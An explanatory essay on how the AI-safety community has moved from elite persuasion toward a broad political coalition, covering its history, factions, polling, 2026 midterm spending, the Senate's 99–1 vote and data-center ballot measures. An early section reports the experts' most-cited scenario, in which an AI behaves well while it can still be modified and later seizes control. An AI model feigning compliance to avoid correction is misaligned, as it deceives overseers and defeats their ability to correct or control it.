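# Building a broad coalition to reduce AI risk

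## The AI-safety community and the question of outside allies

The AI-safety community is the network of researchers, funders, advocacy groups and company staff whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The gravest such risk is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For most of its history the community was small and closely connected. It tried to influence AI through scientists, company leaders and officials, and paid little attention to voters.

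Since 2023, a growing part of the AI-safety community has looked for support outside it, among unions, parents' groups, churches, conservatives and critics of AI's present harms, such as discrimination, deepfakes, job loss and harm to children. People in the community disagree about whether to build a "big tent", a coalition that admits members with different reasons and priorities as long as they back some shared demands.

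### The concern in plain words

The careers organization 80,000 Hours says in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that it began warning about AI risk in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Much of the discussion is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI-safety experts and describes the scenario they raised most often. Someone builds a highly capable AI system that acts on its own and has goals somewhat different from its operators'. It may behave well while they can still modify it, because a modified system would no longer pursue the same goals. Control over the world would help with almost any goal, so the system seizes control, even if it has no malice.

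Seven of the 17 accepted this account to some degree and two explicitly disagreed. Others feared slower routes, such as extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence over events. Many people outside the community already have similar fears about jobs and corporate power, and advocates of a broad coalition rely heavily on that overlap.

### Who formed the community

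Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the AI-safety community to the Extropians, a mid-1990s mailing list whose members wanted technology to remove the limits on human life. Justen works at a journalism center that the community's largest funder supports. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the list as a teenager. Other members included Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. They were enthusiastic about AI at first, and in 1998 Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible. By 2001 he was working on how to make such a system benevolent, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. His blog grew into LessWrong, the online home of the rationalists, a community devoted to thinking clearly and correcting bias. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which for years worked on the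 mathematics of making advanced AI safe.

Effective altruism supplied most of the AI-safety community's money and many of its recruits. The movement grew out of Oxford philosophy circles and uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. Its members started by donating to the world's poorest people. As they gave more weight to future generations, preventing extinction became a higher priority, and by 2019 leading figures ranked rogue AI as the century's most pressing existential threat.

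Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the movement's richest funder. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 but later changed his mind. The organization made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and has since given the cause more than $530 million, by Justen's count.

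The community and the AI companies developed alongside each other. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major funding within weeks. Seven senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly over safety. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Karnofsky, who is married to an Anthropic co-founder, joined the company in January 2025. Some in the community consider Anthropic hypocritical for building what it warns about, while others see it as the careful competitor that can set standards for the rest.

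A common culture held the community together. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes four ways the community's ideas spread: online community-building through career advice and forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Much of the work took place outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a separate intellectual ecosystem that avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

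In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that a handful of funders with the same idea of a good organization chose which AI-safety groups to start, and a handful of talent pipelines, mostly from major English-speaking universities, staffed them. Leicht calls this first chapter astoundingly successful, because in 2021 the community's views were odd enough that its members had more uniting them than dividing them. But the resulting organizations were so similar that outsiders saw a single bloc, and a political mistake by one damaged them all.

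### Why it stayed away from the public

Part of the explanation is that the community thought it could manage without the public. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), the field rested on the idea that a small group of very smart people with enough money and computing power could save the world. Many members expected a technical solution. They had direct access to researchers, executives and policymakers, and explaining the problem to people who didn't draft policy seemed like a waste of time.

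The other part was fear of starting a race. Karnofsky explained how warnings about AI could do this in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, published on the blog Cold Takes in January 2023. To convince someone that hasty AI development is dangerous, a speaker must first convince them that AI will be powerful. The power is easier to grasp than the danger, so the listener may accept only the first point and conclude that the right country or company had better build the technology first. Karnofsky called this the "competition" frame, as opposed to a "caution" frame in which a careless rush leaves everyone worse off. He wrote that he had seen listeners reach this conclusion several times, though he gave no examples, and he worried most about national-security officials.

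The fear has some basis in history. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer, and Justen reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wanted to keep DeepMind from controlling the technology alone. Yet the people who reacted this way were founders and investors, the kind of audience the community had chosen to cultivate. The episodes are therefore evidence that warnings can backfire, but much weaker evidence that keeping the general public out prevents this.

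Karnofsky asked communicators to give people enough understanding to hold their ground in a detailed argument, which is a demanding standard for a mass campaign. He did not recommend silence, but he thought slogans such as "AI development should be illegal!" could do more harm than good.

### What insiders counted as mistakes

McLean's interviews are a rare record of how the community judged these habits. He held them between March 2023 and February 2024, using a standard list of questions that he adjusted as he went. One question was whether the community had made, or was making, any big mistakes. He chose people for diversity of opinion and background, for seniority, and for how easily he could reach them. Several respondents criticized MIRI, but no one from MIRI was available to interview. Everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Because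 the conversations were loosely structured, his counts show how many people raised a point, not how many would have agreed with it.

Eight of the 17 people thought the community was too insular. The only more common complaint, raised by nine, was that it relied too much on abstract theory. The complaints about insularity varied. Two people described a habit of dismissing AI ethics, the research and advocacy tradition that focuses on present harms and on who holds power over AI. Two wanted more contact with universities, and two thought computer scientists undervalued other disciplines. Two objected to off-putting jargon such as "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

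Adam Gleave, who heads the research organization FAR.AI, pointed out that in practice people in AI safety and AI ethics often both want more testing, independent audits, and criteria that a system must meet before release. McLean compared them to environmentalists who care about birds and environmentalists who care about sea levels. Their priorities differ, but they have far more in common with each other than with oil companies.

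Three respondents said the community had underestimated what public support and policy could achieve. Jamie Bernardi attributed this to rationalists' mistrust of governments. Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, suspected that the community was deliberately insular and that people wanted to work only with those who thought as they did. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, instead argued that the community's actions looked much like a bid for power to outsiders, whatever its motives, because it raised large sums, sought influence in companies and governments, and kept information secret. He recommended that it earn legitimacy by being open and explaining itself clearly.

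These responses do not amount to support for a mass movement. Four respondents worried that some voices were already too extreme or too weird, though one disagreed. Three opposed campaigning for a pause on training more capable AI, and one favored it. Nearly half the respondents wanted the community to be less closed, but more of them had professors and social scientists in mind than trade unionists or pastors.

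### The turn outward

The change began during those interviews. In 2023, two public statements brought the subject to a wide audience. One called for a six-month pause, and the other listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that AI-ethics researchers objected that the pause letter overlooked harms AI was already causing.

MIRI then reversed its priorities, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named broad public communication and policy change as the new top priority. Its staff had grown more pessimistic about researchers learning to control advanced AI in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop its development. MIRI said its communications strategy aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

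The change of US administration in 2025 also weakened the case for private access. Leicht argued that the community had been very good at informing receptive policymakers but was much less suited to fights that required leverage. Now the receptive policymakers were gone. Allies of President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, tried to stop states from regulating AI through preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Senate rejected the attempt 99 to 1 in July 2025, after opposition ranging from the Trump strategist Steve Bannon to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Few of those opponents came from the AI-safety community. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes the order as directing his administration to sue states that regulate AI and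 to withhold funds from them.

Also in 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. In *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argued that advocates who think the danger is large should say so, and that they do damage when they retreat to saying that even a very small chance of disaster deserves attention.

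AI-safety advocates found it easier to meet with a senator than to draw a large crowd. In February 2026 Soares and Yudkowsky met Sanders at MIRI's offices. In March Soares spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters that drew, by Transformer's estimate, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

The wider public came to AI politics over other issues, namely jobs, children and the data centers being built near their homes. Events in September brought the public and the AI-safety community together. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) reports that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI chiefs then called for a slowdown. The same month, Bannon and Sanders joined forces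 at a conference in Washington. Both wanted significant restrictions on AI, but Sanders asked for an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI altogether. By the November midterms, AI had become an election issue, and super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, had spent $72.3 million on it.

### The factions

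Anyone seeking allies needs to know which groups exist. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, distinguishes six. The table uses Gage's names for them, and the descriptions of the AI Ethics and MAGA Populist camps draw on McQue.

| Faction | Main position |
|---|---|
| Tech Right (Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz) | AI means abundance. Regulation entrenches big incumbents and helps China, and one federal law should override the states. |
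| AI Safety (Dario Amodei, the Public First network) | Advanced AI could be catastrophic. The leading companies need binding rules now, and both parties must own the issue. |
| AI Ethics (Timnit Gebru) | Society should deal with the harms AI already causes, including bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. |
| AI Populists (Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together) | The problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. |
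| MAGA Populists (Steve Bannon) | AI and the companies behind it threaten jobs, children and traditional values. |
| Pragmatists | They shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. |

This is one organization's classification, and others group people differently. Schneier's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) identifies only three groups. McQue separates effective altruists, who mostly provide money, from "safetyists", who do the research and the campaigning, and adds a group that regards AI as a powerful but normal technology. The choice of classification affects what counts as a broad coalition. For example, an alliance of effective altruists and safety campaigners would include two of McQue's factions but only one of Gage's.

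Shared vocabulary can also hide disagreements between factions. According to an earlier edition of Gage's guide, the AI Safety faction takes "safety" to mean preventing extinction, AI ethicists take it to mean preventing discrimination, and MAGA Populists take it to mean protecting children, while the Tech Right sees it as a scheme by large companies to write rules that suit them. The AI Safety faction is itself split between Yudkowsky's allies, who want to shut development down, and the circle around Coefficient Giving and Anthropic.

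### The dispute over a broader movement

Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the AI-safety community will never match the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone. McCoy said it has to ally with constituencies that have power of their own, and that those people will turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. McCoy argues that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that organized groups will shape what it passes.

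Leicht answers that demands that rally a crowd do not necessarily make good policy, and that a movement that takes up everyone's grievances may drop existential risk, which should be its central concern. He considers expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation the community's best assets, and fears that a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

McCoy describes the benefits of bringing in outside allies, while Leicht describes the drawbacks, and they could both be right. If so, the decision depends on how large the benefits and drawbacks are, which allies are involved, and on what terms they join.

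## How outside support becomes political power

McCoy's case for outside allies rests on the view that legislators act on AI when they expect to gain votes by acting or lose votes by doing nothing. In this account, people first form an opinion. The issue then needs salience, which is how much it affects people's votes and attention, whichever side they take. Organized groups make the opinion visible to a legislator through letters, volunteers, donations and published voting records. The legislator starts to worry about the next election, or to see an opportunity in it. If enough legislators feel the same way, and the leaders who control the agenda allow a vote, a law can pass.

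*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that elites and institutions determine policy more than popular demand does on issues that get little public attention. It also cites a study that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. That is good evidence that organized pressure can work, though it doesn't show how many groups tried and failed. Two of the paper's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

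When an issue gets little public attention, experts can benefit because the decision is left to people they can reach. Lobbyists benefit for the same reason, and the AI industry has more lobbyists than the groups working to reduce AI risk.

Expert advice works best on the content of a bill. An expert can convince a legislator that a problem is real and help write the clause that addresses it, but party leaders decide whether the bill gets a vote. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* gives an example from before the midterms. Leicht argued that GAAIA, a House bill, was worth passing because it would start building the federal machinery that AI governance needs. Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical, and House Democrats signaled strong opposition because they were reluctant to give Republicans a win before an election. Better technical advice would not have changed the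 Democrats' calculation.

### What Americans want

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October, up six points since December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%), independents (56%) and people who said they love the technology (57%) wanted more regulation. Asked to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, and 21% chose AI companies.

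*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported similar views from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. Eight in ten said the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. Republicans and Democrats gave that answer in similar numbers.

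What people would accept in practice is less clear. In a CNBC survey of registered voters, summarized in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, 52% said companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% wanted development to continue. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI altogether and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Politicians on either side of the debate over a pause can therefore cite a majority.

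### How much they care

AI's rank among voters' concerns depends heavily on how pollsters ask. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters to rate 16 issues one at a time. A New York Times/Siena poll, reported in Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026), asked which single issue mattered most. An NBC exit poll, reported in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, asked directly about AI and data centers. The table also includes Navigator's question about priorities and an open-ended question Pew asked in July.

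| Poll (2026) | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Times/Siena, September (Infobae) | The most important issue in deciding your vote | Under 1% (AI or data centers) |
| Pew, July (Pew Research Center) | The one issue you would most like candidates to talk about, in your own words | Not among the answers that 4% or more gave |
| Navigator, October (Navigator Research) | The top five issues for the president and Congress | 21% |
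| Pew, fall (Pew Research Center) | Is this issue very important to your vote? | 44%, 11th of 16 issues |
| NBC exit poll, November (Engadget) | Were AI and data centers a factor in your vote? | 56% said a crucial or major factor |

The Times/Siena poll sampled 1,503 likely voters, according to FOX 5 New York's *Democrats gaining advantage ahead of midterms as Trump's ratings sink*. The results are consistent if AI is a secondary concern for a great many people and the top concern for very few. The more issues a question lets people choose, the more people choose AI. The exit-poll figure is probably the most misleading of the five, because the question prompts people to agree that something in the news mattered to them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors light regulation, points out that AI came last among the factors in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such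 as corruption and the cost of living.

AI is still far from the public's top concern, but its rise is encouraging for advocates. Only 7% of Navigator's respondents put AI among their top five priorities in December 2025. That share rose to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise of any issue Navigator tested that year. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation, which was at 61%.

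Congress seems to have understood voters' priorities accurately. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 6% listed AI and data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 93% listed inflation and the cost of living. A legislator with those advisers had little electoral reason to spend time on AI.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Among worries about AI, existential risk came last in every demographic group, according to Transformer. Yet in various polls about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Evidently, many people agree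 that the danger is real when a pollster raises it, but rank it below problems closer to their own lives.

These rankings predate the public warnings of September 2026, and newer polls don't clearly show whether the rankings have changed. In Navigator's October survey, the leading concern was "safety and security", which 44% of respondents placed in their top two. That option covered cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons as well as AI threatening humanity, so the results don't show which of these threats respondents had in mind.

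People outside the United States also rank AI higher when they can choose several concerns. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm separate from the American political network of the same name. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

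### The 99–1 vote

The Senate's rejection of a ban on state AI laws is the best-known case of a broad coalition defeating the AI industry. In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, but a budget bill needs only a simple majority, so the clause had a real chance of passing. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort in the Senate and tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it would qualify as a budget matter.

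Opponents of the ban had different reasons. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected that it would stop them from protecting consumers. Seventeen Republican governors defended the right of states to make their own laws. Child-safety groups feared losing state rules on chatbots and social media, and unions feared losing rules on AI at work. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban, and would have voted no if she had known. Musicians in Tennessee had recently won a state law against AI imitations of their voices, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to keep it.

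Blackburn's position was decisive. She first agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exceptions for child safety and for people's voices and likenesses. Child-safety advocates and populist conservatives said the exceptions were too weak to protect the laws those exceptions named. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day and proposed an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted it on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

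The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban because his compromise had collapsed and he had nothing to gain from losing on the record. The contest was over a few Republican votes, and governors, attorneys general and activists with a following in the party won those votes.

AI-safety groups including Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president Brad Carson later co-founded the Public First political network, lobbied Senate offices and helped to gather opponents. Their work may have mattered a lot because a handful of senators decided the fight, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the governors' letter or the child-safety campaign. These groups did not supply the electoral threat, since few voters would have punished a senator for ignoring existential risk. A Tennessee senator who overrode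 a law protecting Nashville's musicians, however, could expect a backlash from voters at home.

The coalition also had the easier job because its members only had to agree that the ban was bad, not on a federal law to replace it. The dispute continued after the vote. Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework that called on Congress to override those laws. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC network Leading the Future, urged Congress to adopt the framework.

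### The money in the 2026 midterms

The midterms were the first general election in which groups on several sides of AI policy spent heavily. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single federal law that would override state laws. Public First, whose main known backer was Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards and supported candidates of both parties. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance campaigned to defeat politicians they regarded as close to the AI industry. The table combines figures from Gage and NDTV Profit.

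| Group | Main backers or leaders | Spending | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm | More than $63 million by its own count | 10 of 17 congressional candidates elected |
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 elected, with two races uncalled; lost all three competitive general-election races it entered |
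| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | Part of a $44.4 million total for all groups that favor regulation | All 6 targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees and unions of teachers and professors | Part of the same $44.4 million | All 5 targets lost |

Published totals for the election differ by tens of millions of dollars. Gage's $72.3 million comes from Transformer's tracker, which is based on federal filings. It combines $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from everyone who favored regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. CNBC counted about $78.5 million by October 20. Adding the two networks' totals in the table gives $117 million.

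CNBC's count stopped more than two weeks before Gage's and is still higher, so dates don't explain the differences. The trackers must be counting different things. Gage's figure covers only "independent expenditures", money that a group reports to the Federal Election Commission as spent for or against a federal candidate. Several kinds of spending fall outside it:

- Build American AI spent over $5 million on television in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas, as Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* describes. The Ohio ads praised data centers and endorsed no one, and the group's filings called them "non-candidate issue ads".
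- Public First's nonprofit gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a separate super PAC that spent the same amount on a Colorado primary. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* found that voters could not have known the source before they voted.
- Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida, which is a state office.

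These items account for about $9 million of the roughly $45 million gap. Staff, polling and other advertising by the nonprofits probably make up much of the rest, but the public record does not show this. The $72.3 million is the best figure for comparing the two sides' spending on federal candidates, but it is a low estimate of their total political spending. By that measure, the groups favoring regulation outspent the industry's groups by about three to two.

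Much of this money bought advertising that had nothing to do with AI. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes an ad for a Utah Republican that repeated Trump's praise of her, and another for an Oregon Democrat about local jobs and drug companies. Ads like these can be powerful. A Montana Republican who faced $877,000 of them in a primary lost by 30 points. They can help a candidate win and make the winner grateful to the donor, but the result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

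Politicians don't always side with the groups that spend money on their behalf. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future paid for ads supporting him. After the election, Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI.

### New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher total, which may include spending by allied groups, such as one partly funded by employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%.

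The industry appeared to have won. It had made an example of Bores, the author of an AI law, which gave other legislators a reason to hesitate before writing one. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he rebuffed both sides. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, thought the industry might have done better to back Bores. Encode AI quotes Ball suggesting that Lasher, who unlike Bores supports a moratorium on data centers, could prove worse for the industry.

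The attack also hurt the group that made it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many of the company's employees objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

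Public First had the larger budget and still lost, so the race gives its side little reason to think that money can protect a candidate. The race is more useful as evidence about voters' opinions, because both leading candidates thought it worthwhile to promise AI safety rules, and national swings between parties don't affect a contest within one party. However, Manhattan Democrats are unusually likely to reward that promise, and neither candidate campaigned against such rules.

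### AI and the Democratic wave

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November and won control of both chambers. Several winners had attacked the AI industry. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, Annie Andrews nicknamed Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and defeated her, even though a super PAC close to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, collects these and other cases.

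Most of this would probably have happened without AI. Financial Express' *Democrats gain ground ahead of midterms* reports on a mid-October Times/Siena poll of 3,494 voters, in which Democrats led by 10 points. Sixty-nine percent of voters disapproved of Trump's handling of the cost of living, and 73% disapproved of his handling of gas prices. Respondents most often named the economy, inflation and immigration as the country's most important problem.

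The AI groups' results also mostly followed party lines. The two populist groups' perfect record covers ten people rather than eleven, because both targeted Husted. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, and one case is weak evidence.

Public First comes closer to a fair test because it backed candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won their general-election races, while most of its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in the primary beat a Republican whom Public First had supported. If Public First's support, or its candidates' position on AI, had moved many votes, its Republicans should have done better. These outcomes rule out a large effect in those districts, but not a shift of a point or two. Detecting a shift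 that small would require comparing the margins with those in similar districts where AI played no part.

The exit polls don't show whether data centers changed people's votes either. The Cato Institute notes that voters in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor were more likely to vote Democratic. Some may have switched because of data centers, but others were probably already Democrats who had adopted their candidates' message.

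### Data centers on the ballot

The local votes on data centers are better evidence because people voted on the measure itself, with no party listed beside it. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* counted 41 measures in ten states and one win for the industry, which is the source of the widely repeated score of 40 to 1. The headline overstates the result, since only some of the measures were bans. Others imposed temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use or a requirement for public approval. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which voted down a requirement for public hearings on large projects.

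Later counts are higher. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cites a national total of 47 measures, of which 44 went against data centers, one went in favor and two were undecided. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* also reports 44 approved restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. Ohio's 21 restrictions are compatible with WOWO's 18 communities because Wilmington alone voted on four zoning changes.

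About 80% of Wilmington's voters rejected each of the zoning changes, and nearly 77% in Upper Sandusky approved a ban. Measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so these places are not a random sample of the country. But national polls also show opposition. In Pew's survey, 61% of registered voters said they disliked political leaders who support building data centers nearby, and 8% said they liked them. Republicans disliked such leaders by about three to one.

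Piqua, a small city in Ohio, shows every step of the process. In November 2025 its commissioners approved a data center for Meta. Residents organized, and a year later they voted by two to one to ban data centers within the city limits. They also removed three commissioners from office, including the mayor and vice mayor. Local officials across Ohio who were considering similar applications could see that they might lose office for approving them. After the election an industry group, Infrastructure for America, announced a voluntary pledge on transparency, community investment and pressure on local power and water.

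None of these measures regulates AI models. Voters' reasons were mostly local, such as electricity bills and land use. The result helps the AI-safety community only if those voters will also support its demands.

### Whether public support is enough without organization

McCoy thinks the AI-safety community does its work in the wrong order. In his interview with Transformer, he called its preference for quiet persuasion a kind of "anti-politics". Organizers on the left build campaigns around the people a problem hurts most because, he said, "those are the people that are going to fight the hardest". By that reasoning, a worker who expects to lose a job to AI helps a campaign more than many people who tell a pollster they favor regulation.

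Leicht would rather protect the public support that already exists than risk it on a popular movement. This makes some sense. Legislators have reason to heed public opinion on an issue even before voters care much about it, because an opponent could make them care with a single advertisement. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit after the midterms that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of opposing voters on AI than of the industry's money. If so, experts can keep advising privately, and the polls will give their advice some force.

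So far, the evidence for Leicht's view is strongest when the goal is to block something. The Senate dropped the ban on state AI laws when almost no voters ranked AI as a leading issue. Officials and activists had to warn against the ban, but they did not need a mass movement.

Passing a law is much harder. Two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation in October 2026, but Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI. Such a law needs 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who favors light regulation, or enough votes to override his veto. A determined minority can stop it at several points. Voters rarely punish a legislator who quietly lets a bill die, because they would have to notice the delay, blame someone for it and remember it at the next election. Turning public support into that kind of pressure takes organized groups, which can tell voters who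 is responsible for the delay and remind them before they vote.

The midterms support McCoy's view that organization matters, but they also show that organized groups get attention for their own demands first. The clearest victories went to opponents of data centers, who won limits on data centers. McCoy's answer is that jobs, surveillance and data centers are "symptoms" of the same problem that worries the AI-safety community, which is that a few executives and investors hold enormous power without restraint. Allies who accept that diagnosis may support rules on superintelligence, but people who only want lower electricity bills have no particular reason to.

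### ControlAI's approach in Britain

ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, has tried to reach legislators without building a coalition of voters first. Its staff ask individual parliamentarians for meetings, where they explain the risk of extinction from superintelligence in plain terms. They then ask the parliamentarians to support a public statement calling on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Leticia García Martínez, who led the meetings, wrote that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. About a third were members of the House of Commons, and the others sat in the House of Lords or in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

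By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the statement, including a former defence secretary and a former AI minister. This is a striking result for a small organization, and it undermines the assumption that politicians will not listen to talk of extinction. It also suggests that many had never taken a position because nobody had explained the subject to them.

A politician risks much less by signing a statement than by defying a party leader. Peers never face an election, and the government largely controls which bills the House of Commons debates. At the end of 2025, the government had still not introduced the promised bill. ControlAI had shown that briefings can change what legislators say in public, but its supporters could not make ministers act, and ministers had little reason to fear that voters would punish them for the delay.

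## Conditional commitments as a compromise between worried and unworried people

Unlike ControlAI, Holden Karnofsky looked for a policy that people could support without being convinced of the danger. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, on a plan that would restrict AI companies only if their models proved dangerous.

The plan relies on if-then commitments, which are promises that if an AI model has a specified dangerous ability, specified protections must be in place before work proceeds. A company that can't provide the protections has to stop until it can. This is a conditional pause, whereas an unconditional pause would start now. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is an AI company's published policy linking its models' abilities to the protections they require. ("Scaling" means training larger and more capable models.) The first RSPs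 consisted mainly of if-then commitments. They were an attempt at incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about the reasons.

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky's essay *We're Not Ready* (October 2023) begins by disclosing that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He had also spent months helping to get RSPs adopted. So he was recommending a policy that let his wife's company keep working over one that would have stopped it. One reader thought the first half of the essay came close to arguing for an immediate pause, and asked how much these interests explained its conclusion.

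Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by AI with the wrong goals at between 10% and 90% if developers built very advanced AI soon and on their current course. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would already have halted all work on making general-purpose AI more capable, including work on the chips used to train it. The halt might last for decades, with small advances whenever researchers could show that the next step was safe.

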